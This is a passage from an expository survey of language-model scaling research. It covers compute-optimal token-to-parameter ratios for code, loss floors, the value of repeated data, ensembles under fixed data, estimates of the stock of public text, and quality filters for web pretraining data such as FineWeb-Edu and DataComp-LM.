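|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2657 | 0.2593 | 0.2568 |
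| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2623 | 0.2535 | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2629 | 0.2558 | 0.2585 |

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter, derived from ordinary text, was not optimal for code. A model about a third the size of the one that followed the rule reached a 1.2% lower loss because it trained on 2.7 times as much code. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap is probably real. In Li and colleagues' experiments, random deviations from the fitted curve were at most about 0.002 and shrank as models grew.

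Training on 424 tokens per parameter within the same compute budget required a model 41% smaller, so the higher loss does not show that the extra code did harm. According to the simpler formula, the additional 226 billion tokens lowered the loss by about 0.004, but the smaller model raised it by slightly more. A test for harm would add data while keeping the model the same. The 117 earlier runs did this, and loss kept falling even for the smallest model, which trained on up to 637 tokens per parameter.

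Both formulas somewhat overestimated how well more data can make up for fewer parameters. They predicted that the run at 424 tokens per parameter would beat the run at 20, but it did slightly worse. Three data points are also only enough to estimate the best ratio roughly. Farseer gives 150 tokens per parameter for this budget, while the constants of the simpler formula imply about 190.

A model can keep learning past the ratio of tokens to parameters that is best for a fixed training budget. The three-billion-parameter model in *daVinci-LLM* kept improving on code until about 4 trillion tokens, or more than 1,000 per parameter.

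### Whether code needs more data than other text

Luo and colleagues found a higher optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters for code than for ordinary text at every compute budget they studied, and the gap widened as compute grew. Their explanation is that programs reuse a limited set of structures, so a model learns the common patterns early and then needs many tokens to encounter anything new. But their comparison used different training and test data for code and text, which could also affect the ratio.

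In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) compared code and factual knowledge more directly by testing the same models on both. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and found the size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to each set of questions. For the same compute, the best model for coding tasks was smaller and trained on more tokens than the best model for factual questions. They found this pattern on half of their datasets and then confirmed it on the other half.

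Some of the difference came from the training mixture, which was about 20% code. When Roberts and colleagues raised the share of code to over 80% at the smallest budget, the best model size for coding tasks increased, presumably because code was no longer so scarce. With equal shares of relevant data, factual questions still needed more parameters than coding tasks did. The choice of test set also changed the best model size, by more than 30% at the smallest budget and more than 10% at the three largest. The ratio of 150 is therefore specific to Luo and colleagues' data and test, though independent evidence supports the direction of their result.

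When the ratio of tokens to parameters is high, the supply of code limits model size in practice. At 150 tokens per parameter, one pass over the 896 billion tokens in Luo and colleagues' collection would be enough for a model of about 6 billion parameters. They suggest that this shortage, together with the cost of running large models, explains why most specialised code models are small.

### The question of a floor

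The simpler formula has a floor, or irreducible loss, of 0.2193. If that floor is right, further scaling could lower the best loss in the fixed-budget test by at most 14%. Farseer, fitted to the same 117 runs, has a floor of practically zero (0.0000008). Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that performance may have no ceiling.

The two formulas also give different loss limits for particular models. With unlimited code, the 2.27-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of about 0.235 under the simpler formula and 0.196 under Farseer. Both formulas fit the measured runs well, so those runs cannot show which limit is correct.

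Farseer's better predictions do not establish that the loss floor is near zero, because the formula breaks down far outside the range of the experiments. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on a single token, the fitted constants give a loss below 0.1, less than half the lowest loss the team measured. The near-zero floor comes from extrapolating the same formula to even larger models.

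Luo and colleagues also argue from theory that a model able to use a whole passage of 4,095 tokens could in principle predict the next token with certainty, because almost every passage of that length occurs only once in a training set and so has only one recorded next token. But this describes memorising the training set, and the team measured loss on code the models had never seen. Two programmers can write identical files up to some line and then name the next variable differently, so no amount of training can show which name a new file will use. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that neither more parameters nor more data can reduce loss below a minimum set by the uncertainty remaining in the data.

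There is almost certainly some floor for new code, but its height is hard to estimate. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor out of a fit to six existing models changed the estimated exponent for size by nearly a factor of two. A higher floor and a slower decline can fit the same flattening curve, and only runs much closer to the limit would distinguish them. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) also notes that estimated limits depend on the runs and formula researchers choose.

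If models were close to a loss floor, the division of compute between model size and training data would hardly affect their loss. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that, under the simpler formula, all reasonable divisions give nearly the same loss at very large budgets. In Luo and colleagues' test, the losses still differed by 1% to 2%, so those models probably had room to improve.

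### Better code or more of it

Luo and colleagues' experiments show gains from more code. But they think, though they did not test it, that developers would do better to improve the code's quality than to simply collect more, because so much of each additional billion tokens is repetitive. They suggest, for example, including complex code more often.

*UltraData-Code* (2026) provides such a test, with code in 11 programming languages. It continued training a model on either a source collection or code selected from it, and reports average scores on EvalPlus, a benchmark based on HumanEval and MBPP:

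| Training data | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source collection | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| Selected code | 31.4% | 47.0% |

Training on 10 billion tokens of selected code produced higher benchmark scores than training on 100 billion tokens from the source collection. Adding data also helped more when the code was better: ten times as many tokens added 3 points with the source collection and almost 16 with the selected code. This is some evidence that quality changes the shape of the scaling curve as well as its starting point. However, the code was selected for relevance, so part of the gain may come from similarity to the benchmarks, and two amounts of data are too few to establish a curve.

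### Adding ordinary text

If code is scarce, a developer could add ordinary text, which is more plentiful. Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 runs with two mixtures of code and text, one with 30% text and the other with 70%. They compared models at equal numbers of code tokens, so the text was extra. A model trained on the 30% mixture used 43% more tokens in total than its counterpart trained on code alone.

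Adding text to the training data lowered the loss on code only for small models trained on little code. At 32 million parameters, the 30% mixture was better than pure code up to almost 300 code tokens per parameter. At 173 million the advantage nearly disappeared, and at 940 million pure code was better at every ratio, even though the mixed models trained on more tokens and used more compute.

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. The team trained no models with fewer than 200 million parameters, so the results for the smallest models are extrapolated from the fitted curves. The team also tested only two mixtures, and a smaller share of text might have done better. It measured only how well the models predicted code, whereas a programming assistant also has to understand requests in English.

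An earlier OpenAI experiment supports the benefit for small datasets more firmly. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained only on Python with models trained first on English text and then on Python. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, training on text first helped as much as adding roughly 1,000 times more Python. When Python was plentiful, however, small models that had started with text did worse than those trained only on Python, even after training on far more Python than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification" because the earlier training seemed to make the models less able to adapt.

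### Differences between programming languages

Luo and colleagues combined many programming languages and fitted one curve to all of them. In December 2025, Yang, Guo and colleagues examined languages separately in *Scaling Laws for Code*, which has the same main title as Luo and colleagues' paper. They did more than 1,000 runs, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and datasets of up to a trillion tokens. In 420 of the runs, they trained each model on one of seven languages, using ten model sizes and between 2 and 64 billion tokens.

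Python had the largest exponents for both model size and data, so its loss fell fastest with scale, while Rust's exponents were notably smaller. C# had the lowest estimated loss floor, followed by Java and Rust, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Yang and colleagues attribute this order to how strict each language is. C# requires programmers to state data types and follow fixed patterns, which makes the next token easier to predict, whereas Python allows more variety.

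A language with a low loss floor is not necessarily easier to program in. Loss is an average per token, and a verbose language has many predictable tokens that bring the average down. A Python program may have a higher loss per token than an equivalent program in a verbose language but fewer tokens, so the two programs could be equally hard to predict as a whole.

The team also tested whether code in one language helps with another. Each model trained on 128 billion tokens, either two passes over 64 billion tokens of one language or one pass over those tokens plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. For six of the seven languages, adding a second language led to lower loss than repeating the first. Java improved most. Its loss fell by about 20% when the second language was C#, which has similar syntax and structure.

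Python was the exception, as adding Java reduced its loss by 1.4% but every other language increased it slightly, by up to 2.7%. The comparison measures the benefit of adding another language over repeating the same code, and fresh code in the original language might have done better still. Some losses are listed under different languages in the paper's table and its text, so the smaller differences between language pairs are uncertain.

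Yang and colleagues used these results to choose a mix of programming languages. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on 350 billion tokens of code and 50 billion of web text. One model had equal amounts of each language, while the other had more Python and less of the languages whose loss levels off early. The second model scored higher on average at writing and translating programs, without doing much worse in any language. Since the amount of code was the same, the gain came entirely from the mix of languages.

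### Disagreement over size and data

The two papers reach almost opposite estimates of how loss responds to scale:

| Fit | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Yang and colleagues, best mixture | 0.22 | 0.69 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that adding data helps more than adding parameters. Luo and colleagues emphasise how well code models improve with size, but also find that these models need unusually large amounts of data. The two groups' practical advice sounds similar, but their reasons conflict.

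An exponent determines how quickly a penalty shrinks, but the gain from the next doubling also depends on how large the penalty still is. In Luo and colleagues' fit, the data penalty shrinks slowly and so remains large, which is why doubling the data helped more in the example with 6.37 billion parameters. In Yang and colleagues' fit, the data penalty shrinks quickly, so more data helps a lot at first but soon makes little difference. Yang and colleagues do not state the constants A and B alongside these exponents, and both are needed to calculate where that happens.

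The conflict is clearer for growing budgets. If a is the exponent for size and b the exponent for data, the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute, C, as follows:

D/N is proportional to C^((a − b)/(a + b))

If compute increases 100-fold, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters triples under Luo and colleagues' exponents but falls to about a tenth of its original value under Yang and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues treat a high data exponent as a reason to use larger training sets, but in this formula it means that most additional compute should go into larger models.

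Luo and colleagues' estimate is probably the better guide to ordinary pretraining on code. They tested its main prediction by training new models, and the run with 150 tokens per parameter beat the run with 20, as predicted. Yang and colleagues' exponents come from a combined fit to two tasks, writing programs and translating them between languages. In translation, the original program determines much of the answer, so loss may respond to scale differently. Their separate fits for 42 translation directions gave data exponents from 0.08 to 1.20 and size exponents from 0.07 to 1.32, so 0.69 is unlikely to be a general property of code.

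### From lower loss to solved problems

Luo and colleagues measured only loss, so their results don't show how many more problems a model would solve after training on more code. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared loss with benchmark scores and found a nearly straight-line relationship, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on each of three coding benchmarks.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison with newer models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and a wider range of tasks. They measured loss on GitHub code published after the models' training data. Before testing, they briefly trained each model on up to 4,995 examples to correct the format of its answers, because formatting errors can hide a model's ability. StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on MBPP+ before this training and one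 after it.

Xuyang and colleagues found that the logarithm of the combined score rose almost linearly as loss fell, with a correlation of −0.956. Each equal reduction in loss therefore multiplies the score by the same factor, so a strong model gains more percentage points than a weak one, though this cannot continue as scores approach 100%. The relationship was much weaker for individual tasks and for SQL, a database language, and it did not hold on one multilingual benchmark. Xuyang and colleagues say it is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's score. The 1.2% reduction in loss from Luo and colleagues' better division of compute therefore probably makes a model somewhat better at programming, but nobody can calculate how many more HumanEval problems it would solve.

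It is more accurate to predict scores without using loss at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted a formula to the share of problems solved, Q:

−log Q = A/N^a + B/D^b

If Q is the score, −log Q can fall to zero because a perfect score is possible, at least if the questions have no errors. More data has diminishing returns here too, and its effect depends on the starting score. If scaling reduces −log Q by a fifth, a score of 10% rises to about 16%, 50% rises to 57%, and 90% rises to only 92%.

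For models with a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the team fitted a version of the formula that depends only on compute to smaller runs, then used it to predict the HumanEval scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 1.7 percentage points. Across all benchmarks, predicting loss and then converting it into a score produced about three times the relative error of predicting scores directly, because errors in the two steps compounded.

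Yang and colleagues' larger models also solved more problems. With training data fixed at a trillion tokens, average pass@1 in five programming languages rose from 9.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 32.5% at 7 billion. Yang and colleagues did not run a matching series on this benchmark with model size fixed and data increasing, so these scores don't show whether adding parameters or data improves performance more.

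Krajewski and colleagues' results also depended on the training data. Their main mixture was 15% code, 10% mathematics and the rest web text. When they trained models only on web pages from C4, general knowledge scores still improved with compute, but coding scores stayed at chance.

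## Repeating good data when it runs short

Luo and colleagues had enough code that none of their runs repeated a file. Developers who filter strictly often don't have enough data to avoid repetition. If a developer starts with 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth, a run of 15 trillion tokens, the length of Llama 3's, would require 15 passes over the selected text. The developer could instead loosen the filter and add worse text. The better option depends on how quickly good text becomes less useful as a model trains on it again.

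### Four passes and forty

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured this loss of value in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on web text from C4 for up to 1,500 epochs. In the main comparison, they fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens and varied how many of those tokens were unique. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion. In a run of 44 epochs, loss began to rise partway through.

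They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × r × (1 − e^(−k/r))

U is the number of unique tokens and k is the number of repeats, or epochs minus one. The constant r sets how quickly repeats lose value. The team estimated r at 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. D′ replaces D in the scaling law.

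With 100 billion unique tokens and the paper's constants for C4, the formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Data term in the loss | Data term if all tokens were fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.085 | 0.074 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.075 | 0.053 |
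| No limit | – | 1.64 trillion | 0.073 | – |

Training for four epochs on the same text is equivalent to training on 3.7 epochs of fresh text, so the difference in loss between four repeated epochs and four fresh ones is hard to detect. Forty epochs are equivalent to only 15 fresh ones. Going from 4 to 40 takes ten times the compute but only quadruples the effective data, and the fortieth pass adds 8% as much as a pass over fresh text would. No number of passes can be equivalent to more than 16.4 epochs of fresh text.

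That ceiling partly reflects the form of the equation, in which the benefit of extra epochs can fall to zero but not below it. Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which extra epochs clearly did harm, because the formula could not represent such runs.

The team applied the same kind of discount to model size and found that excess parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens, so they recommended spending slightly more of any extra compute on epochs than on parameters. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and equal compute, a model with 27% fewer parameters, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than one sized by Chinchilla's rule.

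### Why four epochs is not a fixed limit

Later work suggests that the number of useful epochs depends on the model as well as the text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. They compared each run with one pass over the same text and one pass over an equal number of fresh tokens. A token's second appearance was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh token. The average value of repeats fell to half after four or five epochs in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

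The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues puts that point much later, at about 25 epochs. Training methods may explain some of the gap. Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, a common safeguard that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. They also kept the runs in which repetition did harm.

They found that the cost of repetition, compared with fresh text, followed a simple rule:

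extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = k × N/U

In this formula, z is the number of repeats divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter mean three repeats of five unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 and repetition raises the loss by about 0.01 bits per byte. If the model is ten times larger and the text stays the same, this increase is about twelve times as large.

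When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more unique text, the best number stayed near 4. This difference explains why studies have disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition.

Studies still disagree about how the value of repeated tokens changes as tokens per parameter increase. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated this value from fitted curves and found that it falls. Chai and Xiong compared measured losses and found that it rises. Comparing measured losses is probably more reliable, because small errors in a fitted curve greatly change the estimated value of a token where the curve is nearly flat.

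Repetition worked less well for code than for prose. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs was about four for web pages and three or fewer for GitHub code. After 12 epochs, the web models were still better than after one, while the code models were clearly worse. Chai and Xiong link this to code's predictability, since repetition did the most harm with the most repetitive kinds of text. But their formula implies almost no harm from IBM's five passes over rewritten code, because that run had about 40 unique tokens per parameter. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain that run's lower HumanEval score.

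The order of repeats also matters. Training on each portion of the data several times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole set before starting again.

### Filling the gap with code

A developer short of ordinary text can also add code. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replacing different shares of the English text with Python. Average scores on 19 language tasks did not fall until code made up more than half of the data, and then fell quickly. Two tasks improved as soon as the team added any code. One was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. Code may help with these because both programs and the puzzles require a model to keep track of changing states.

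The team suggests adding an equal amount of code to a text collection and training on the mix for four epochs, which gives eight times as many tokens as the original text. They expect this to work about as well as eight times as much unique data. That is plausible for average performance across their tasks, but code cannot supply facts that appear only in the missing text, so scores on knowledge tests could still be lower.

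In the 2024 paper *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at the AI company Cohere found that training on code can improve performance on general tasks. They trained models with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Compared with training only on text, adding code produced relative gains of up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% on world knowledge. These were the largest gains they found, so they do not mean that any amount of code will help. Improving the quality of the code also helped on all types of task.

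The benefit seems to be mainly one-way, since adding ordinary text made all but the smallest of Luo and colleagues' models worse at predicting code.

### The best filter depends on compute

If repeated text loses value, a strict filter should work best in short runs. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. For one version, they used the filter behind LAION, a public dataset, to keep only the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched their images.

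After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was on average 7.5% more accurate across 18 tasks than the model trained on unfiltered data. Its lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million examples it was less accurate. By then each filtered pair had appeared about 35 times, and each unfiltered pair only three or four times.

The best cut-off for a similar filter also changed with compute. Keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs worked best for 32 million training examples, while keeping 40% worked best for 640 million. A developer who chose the cut-off in a short trial would therefore have discarded too many pairs for the longer run.

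The exact crossover does not apply to language models. CLIP learns by comparing pairs with one another, so doubling the dataset quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that the crossover might come later with a larger pool.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, ran a similar comparison with web text. They used DCLM-baseline, which contains the documents that a classifier ranked in the top 10% of a larger web collection, RefinedWeb. For the same number of training tokens, ten epochs on DCLM-baseline produced better scores than one pass over RefinedWeb. This held at several compute budgets, but only after they increased weight decay.

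At the largest budget, the model had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. The scores below are normalised averages over 22 tasks, all with DCLM-baseline:

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling weight decay recovered more than half of the score lost by training on the same text for ten epochs. Since the text didn't change, that part of the drop came from the training method. Better training might also have reduced the rest, but unique text of the same quality would have avoided it.

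However, Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, repeating the larger collection a few times will be better than repeating the selected one many times. That agrees with the CLIP experiment, where the filter lost its advantage only after dozens of repeats.

A developer can also repeat some documents more than others. Fang and colleagues chose 138 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline to train models with 7 billion parameters. When they could draw on trillions of tokens, taking one copy of each of the best documents worked best. When they had only about twice as many tokens as they needed, repeating the best documents several times and including weaker ones less often worked better.

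### InfoLaw

In May 2026, ByteDance researchers proposed a formula for choosing how often to repeat text of each quality. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, ranked web pages with two quality classifiers and divided them into six groups, from the top 5% to the bottom 20%. They then estimated how much information a model gains from each group:

information = f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

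M is the number of unique tokens from the group, R is how many times the model trains on them, and K is the total number of training tokens. The value f represents quality and falls by about 60% from each group to the next. The last factor approaches 1 as R rises, so further repeats add less and less. It approaches 1 sooner for larger models because λ increases with model size. The formula adds up the groups' contributions and predicts loss from the total.

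The team fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, then tested it on other mixtures and on models of up to 7 billion. Its average error was 0.15%, but even small errors can put mixtures in the wrong order because doubling the information lowers the predicted loss by only 3%. Across 25 new mixtures, predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76. The formula can therefore identify promising mixtures but cannot reliably rank those with similar losses.

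With a pool of 500 billion tokens, it recommends these mixtures:

| Parameters | Training tokens | From the top 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Passes over the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | 0% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

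Larger models and longer runs need more variety, which agrees with the experiments on repetition and filtering. But even the last mixture uses almost nothing from the bottom 60% of the pool and repeats the best pages about 16 times. These mixtures are predictions, but Liu and colleagues tested a recommended mixture on a 2.5-billion-parameter model, and it achieved a lower loss than their preset mixtures.

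Small trials can mislead developers about mixtures for the same reason they can about filters. A source of 10 billion tokens can supply a tenth of a 100-billion-token trial without repetition, but to supply a tenth of a 10-trillion-token run, it must appear 100 times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) recommends shrinking every source for the trial so that each one repeats as often as it will in the full run. With this change, predictions from small trials held up at larger scales.

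### Fixed data and unlimited compute

The amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite these figures as a reason to ask how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, a very small amount, so that they could train models far larger than usual for the data.

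With standard methods, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each. The lowest loss was about 3.75.

Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay for each model size. The largest models needed a value of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

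Averaging the predictions of several models trained separately on the same data, called an ensemble, improved the results further. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues suggest that each model picks up different useful patterns by chance. They estimate that the loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of the models grew without limit, and that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

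That figure depends on extrapolating twice, to infinite ensembles and infinitely large models. The largest directly measured gain was 3.75 times, from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. By the 6ND rule, training those five models took roughly 10,000 times the compute that Chinchilla's rule prescribes for 200 million tokens.

Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process the input. To avoid this, the team had eight models generate text and trained one new model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model was an eighth the size of the ensemble and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over a single model. Here too, training on synthetic text together with real text did not cause model collapse.

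In a more practical test, the team continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion. The paper describes this as using 17.5 times less data. But the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, and better ones might have raised its score too. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches (the groups of text a model processes between corrections) were enough to raise the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

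The standard method's loss stopped improving at 3.75, but other methods reached a lower loss with the same text, so that limit came from the method rather than the data. Better methods still could not make up for all the missing text. From fitted curves, Kim and colleagues estimated a loss of about 1.9 with unlimited data, far below the 3.17 they estimated for 200 million tokens. As the amount of data grew, the curves for the old and new methods fell at similar rates towards similar minimum losses. Better training therefore had an effect like multiplying the amount of data by a constant, at least up to the 1.6 billion tokens they tested.

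Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added an overfitting penalty to the scaling law, so that extra epochs can raise the predicted loss. Strong weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that this approach still stopped working at larger compute budgets when developers kept the same settings for every run. With 100 million tokens, loss fell to 3.35 and then rose as compute increased. They fitted rules for adjusting the settings. For example, doubling the number of epochs raises the best weight decay by about 58%, and doubling the amount of unique text lowers it by about 45%. With these rules and ensembles of models, loss kept falling, to 3.27 with the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as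 much.

A public challenge called Slowrun asks participants to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens, with no limit on compute. *q0* (2026) reports that its baseline method matches reference models trained on a billion tokens. Gains this large suggest that ordinary pretraining leaves much of the information in its text unused. But nobody has shown that the gains hold for trillions of tokens, where the extra compute would be far harder to provide.

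### The stock of human text and code

How soon repetition becomes unavoidable depends on how much text exists. The research group Epoch AI's current estimate, published in June 2024, is that the effective stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, *Will we run out of data?*, 2024). The estimate allows for several epochs and excludes private messages, synthetic text and text too poor to train on.

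The team gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how developers train their models. If they follow Chinchilla's ratio, the stock is enough for a run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which the team expected in 2028. If they train smaller models on more text, the stock runs out sooner, with a forecast of 2027 at five times Chinchilla's ratio.

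The first year of that range has almost passed. The training sets that developers have publicly described are still much smaller than the estimated stock. For instance, JD.com trained JoyAI-LLM Flash on about 20 trillion tokens, or 7% of that stock.

In 2022, Epoch AI had estimated that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It revised that estimate mostly because of new findings about training. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. The finding that models can train on the same text for several epochs raised it another two to five times. The effective stock therefore depends partly on current methods, and better filters or stronger regularisation could raise it again.

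Running out of new text would not stop progress immediately either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that training larger and larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could bring as much improvement as up to 100 times more compute would if there were enough text. After that, progress would level off unless developers found other data or better methods.

The stock of public code is much smaller than the stock of text and less well measured, and existing collections give only a minimum. Luo and colleagues' collection would have had about 1.1 trillion tokens if they had kept all their HTML, which is less than half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate for text. At their best ratio of tokens to parameters, four passes over the code they kept would be enough to train a model with about 24 billion parameters. That would still leave 37 unique tokens per parameter, so by Chai and Xiong's formula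 the repetition should do little harm. However, they derived the formula from web pages, and code tolerates repetition less well.

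## Web text with and without quality filters

Developers usually use a classifier to sort web pages by quality, which lets them choose between repeating good pages and adding worse ones. At the training budgets most teams have, keeping only the highest-scoring pages brings large gains. In May 2026, however, three researchers at Stanford found that large models trained for long enough did better on raw web pages than on any of five filtered versions.

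### FineWeb-Edu

*The FineWeb Datasets* describes two collections from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. One of them, FineWeb, has 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. Hugging Face cleaned the text with fixed rules, three of which drop pages with many duplicated lines, many very short lines or few lines that end in punctuation. Together, these three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised average test scores by about 1%.

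For FineWeb-Edu, the team used a method close to phi-1's. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and instructed it to focus on school-level knowledge so that the ratings would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings and ran it on all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 GPU-hours. Pages that scored at least 3 contained 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the total.

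The team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection, so size and compute were equal. FineWeb-Edu raised the score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Because the team cut large benchmarks to 1,000 questions, the MMLU gain is only about two standard errors, while the ARC gain is about five. Some of the ARC gain probably comes from relevance, since the filter selected text with school-level knowledge, which ARC tests.

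The filter also narrowed the range of topics, favouring pages about education and history over pages about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on plain FineWeb was better at predicting ordinary web pages and social media posts, while the FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code.

Removing copies was less safe for web pages than for code. Removing near-copies across all 96 snapshots shrank 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but hardly improved the resulting model. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that remained was worse training data than the nine-tenths removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. Pages worth keeping online probably reappear in later snapshots, so this method removed them from the older ones and left the rest. Removing copies within each snapshot separately kept 20 trillion tokens and worked much better.

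### DataComp-LM

Teams that propose filters often test them with different models and training settings, which makes their results hard to compare. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) assembled 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text for *DataComp-LM* and fixed the training program at each of five scales, so that only the dataset could change. Their main score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

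They compared several filters using models with 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion training tokens. Each filter started from pages that had passed rules copied from RefinedWeb. A model trained on those pages without further filtering scored 27.5. Keeping only the pages most central in the web's network of links, a rough equivalent of GitHub stars, lowered the score to 26.1. Keeping the pages that a language model judged helpful raised it from 27.5 to 28.6, and filtering with fastText, a much simpler classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words, raised it to 30.2.

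The classifier learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. Li and colleagues varied the good examples and the share of pages kept, this time with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens:

| Examples of good text | Pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data and popular Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 |
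| The same | 20% | 38.7 |
| A mixture like the one used for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Web pages that Reddit users had linked to | 10% | 34.7 |

RefinedWeb, which was filtered with rules but no classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale. A classifier trained to find pages like Wikipedia was therefore no better than rules alone, although Wikipedia is a standard example of good writing. The examples that worked best for training a classifier were questions with clear answers, and most of the tests also consist of questions. As with the classifiers for Arctic-SnowCoder, relevance to the test probably explains part of the gain.

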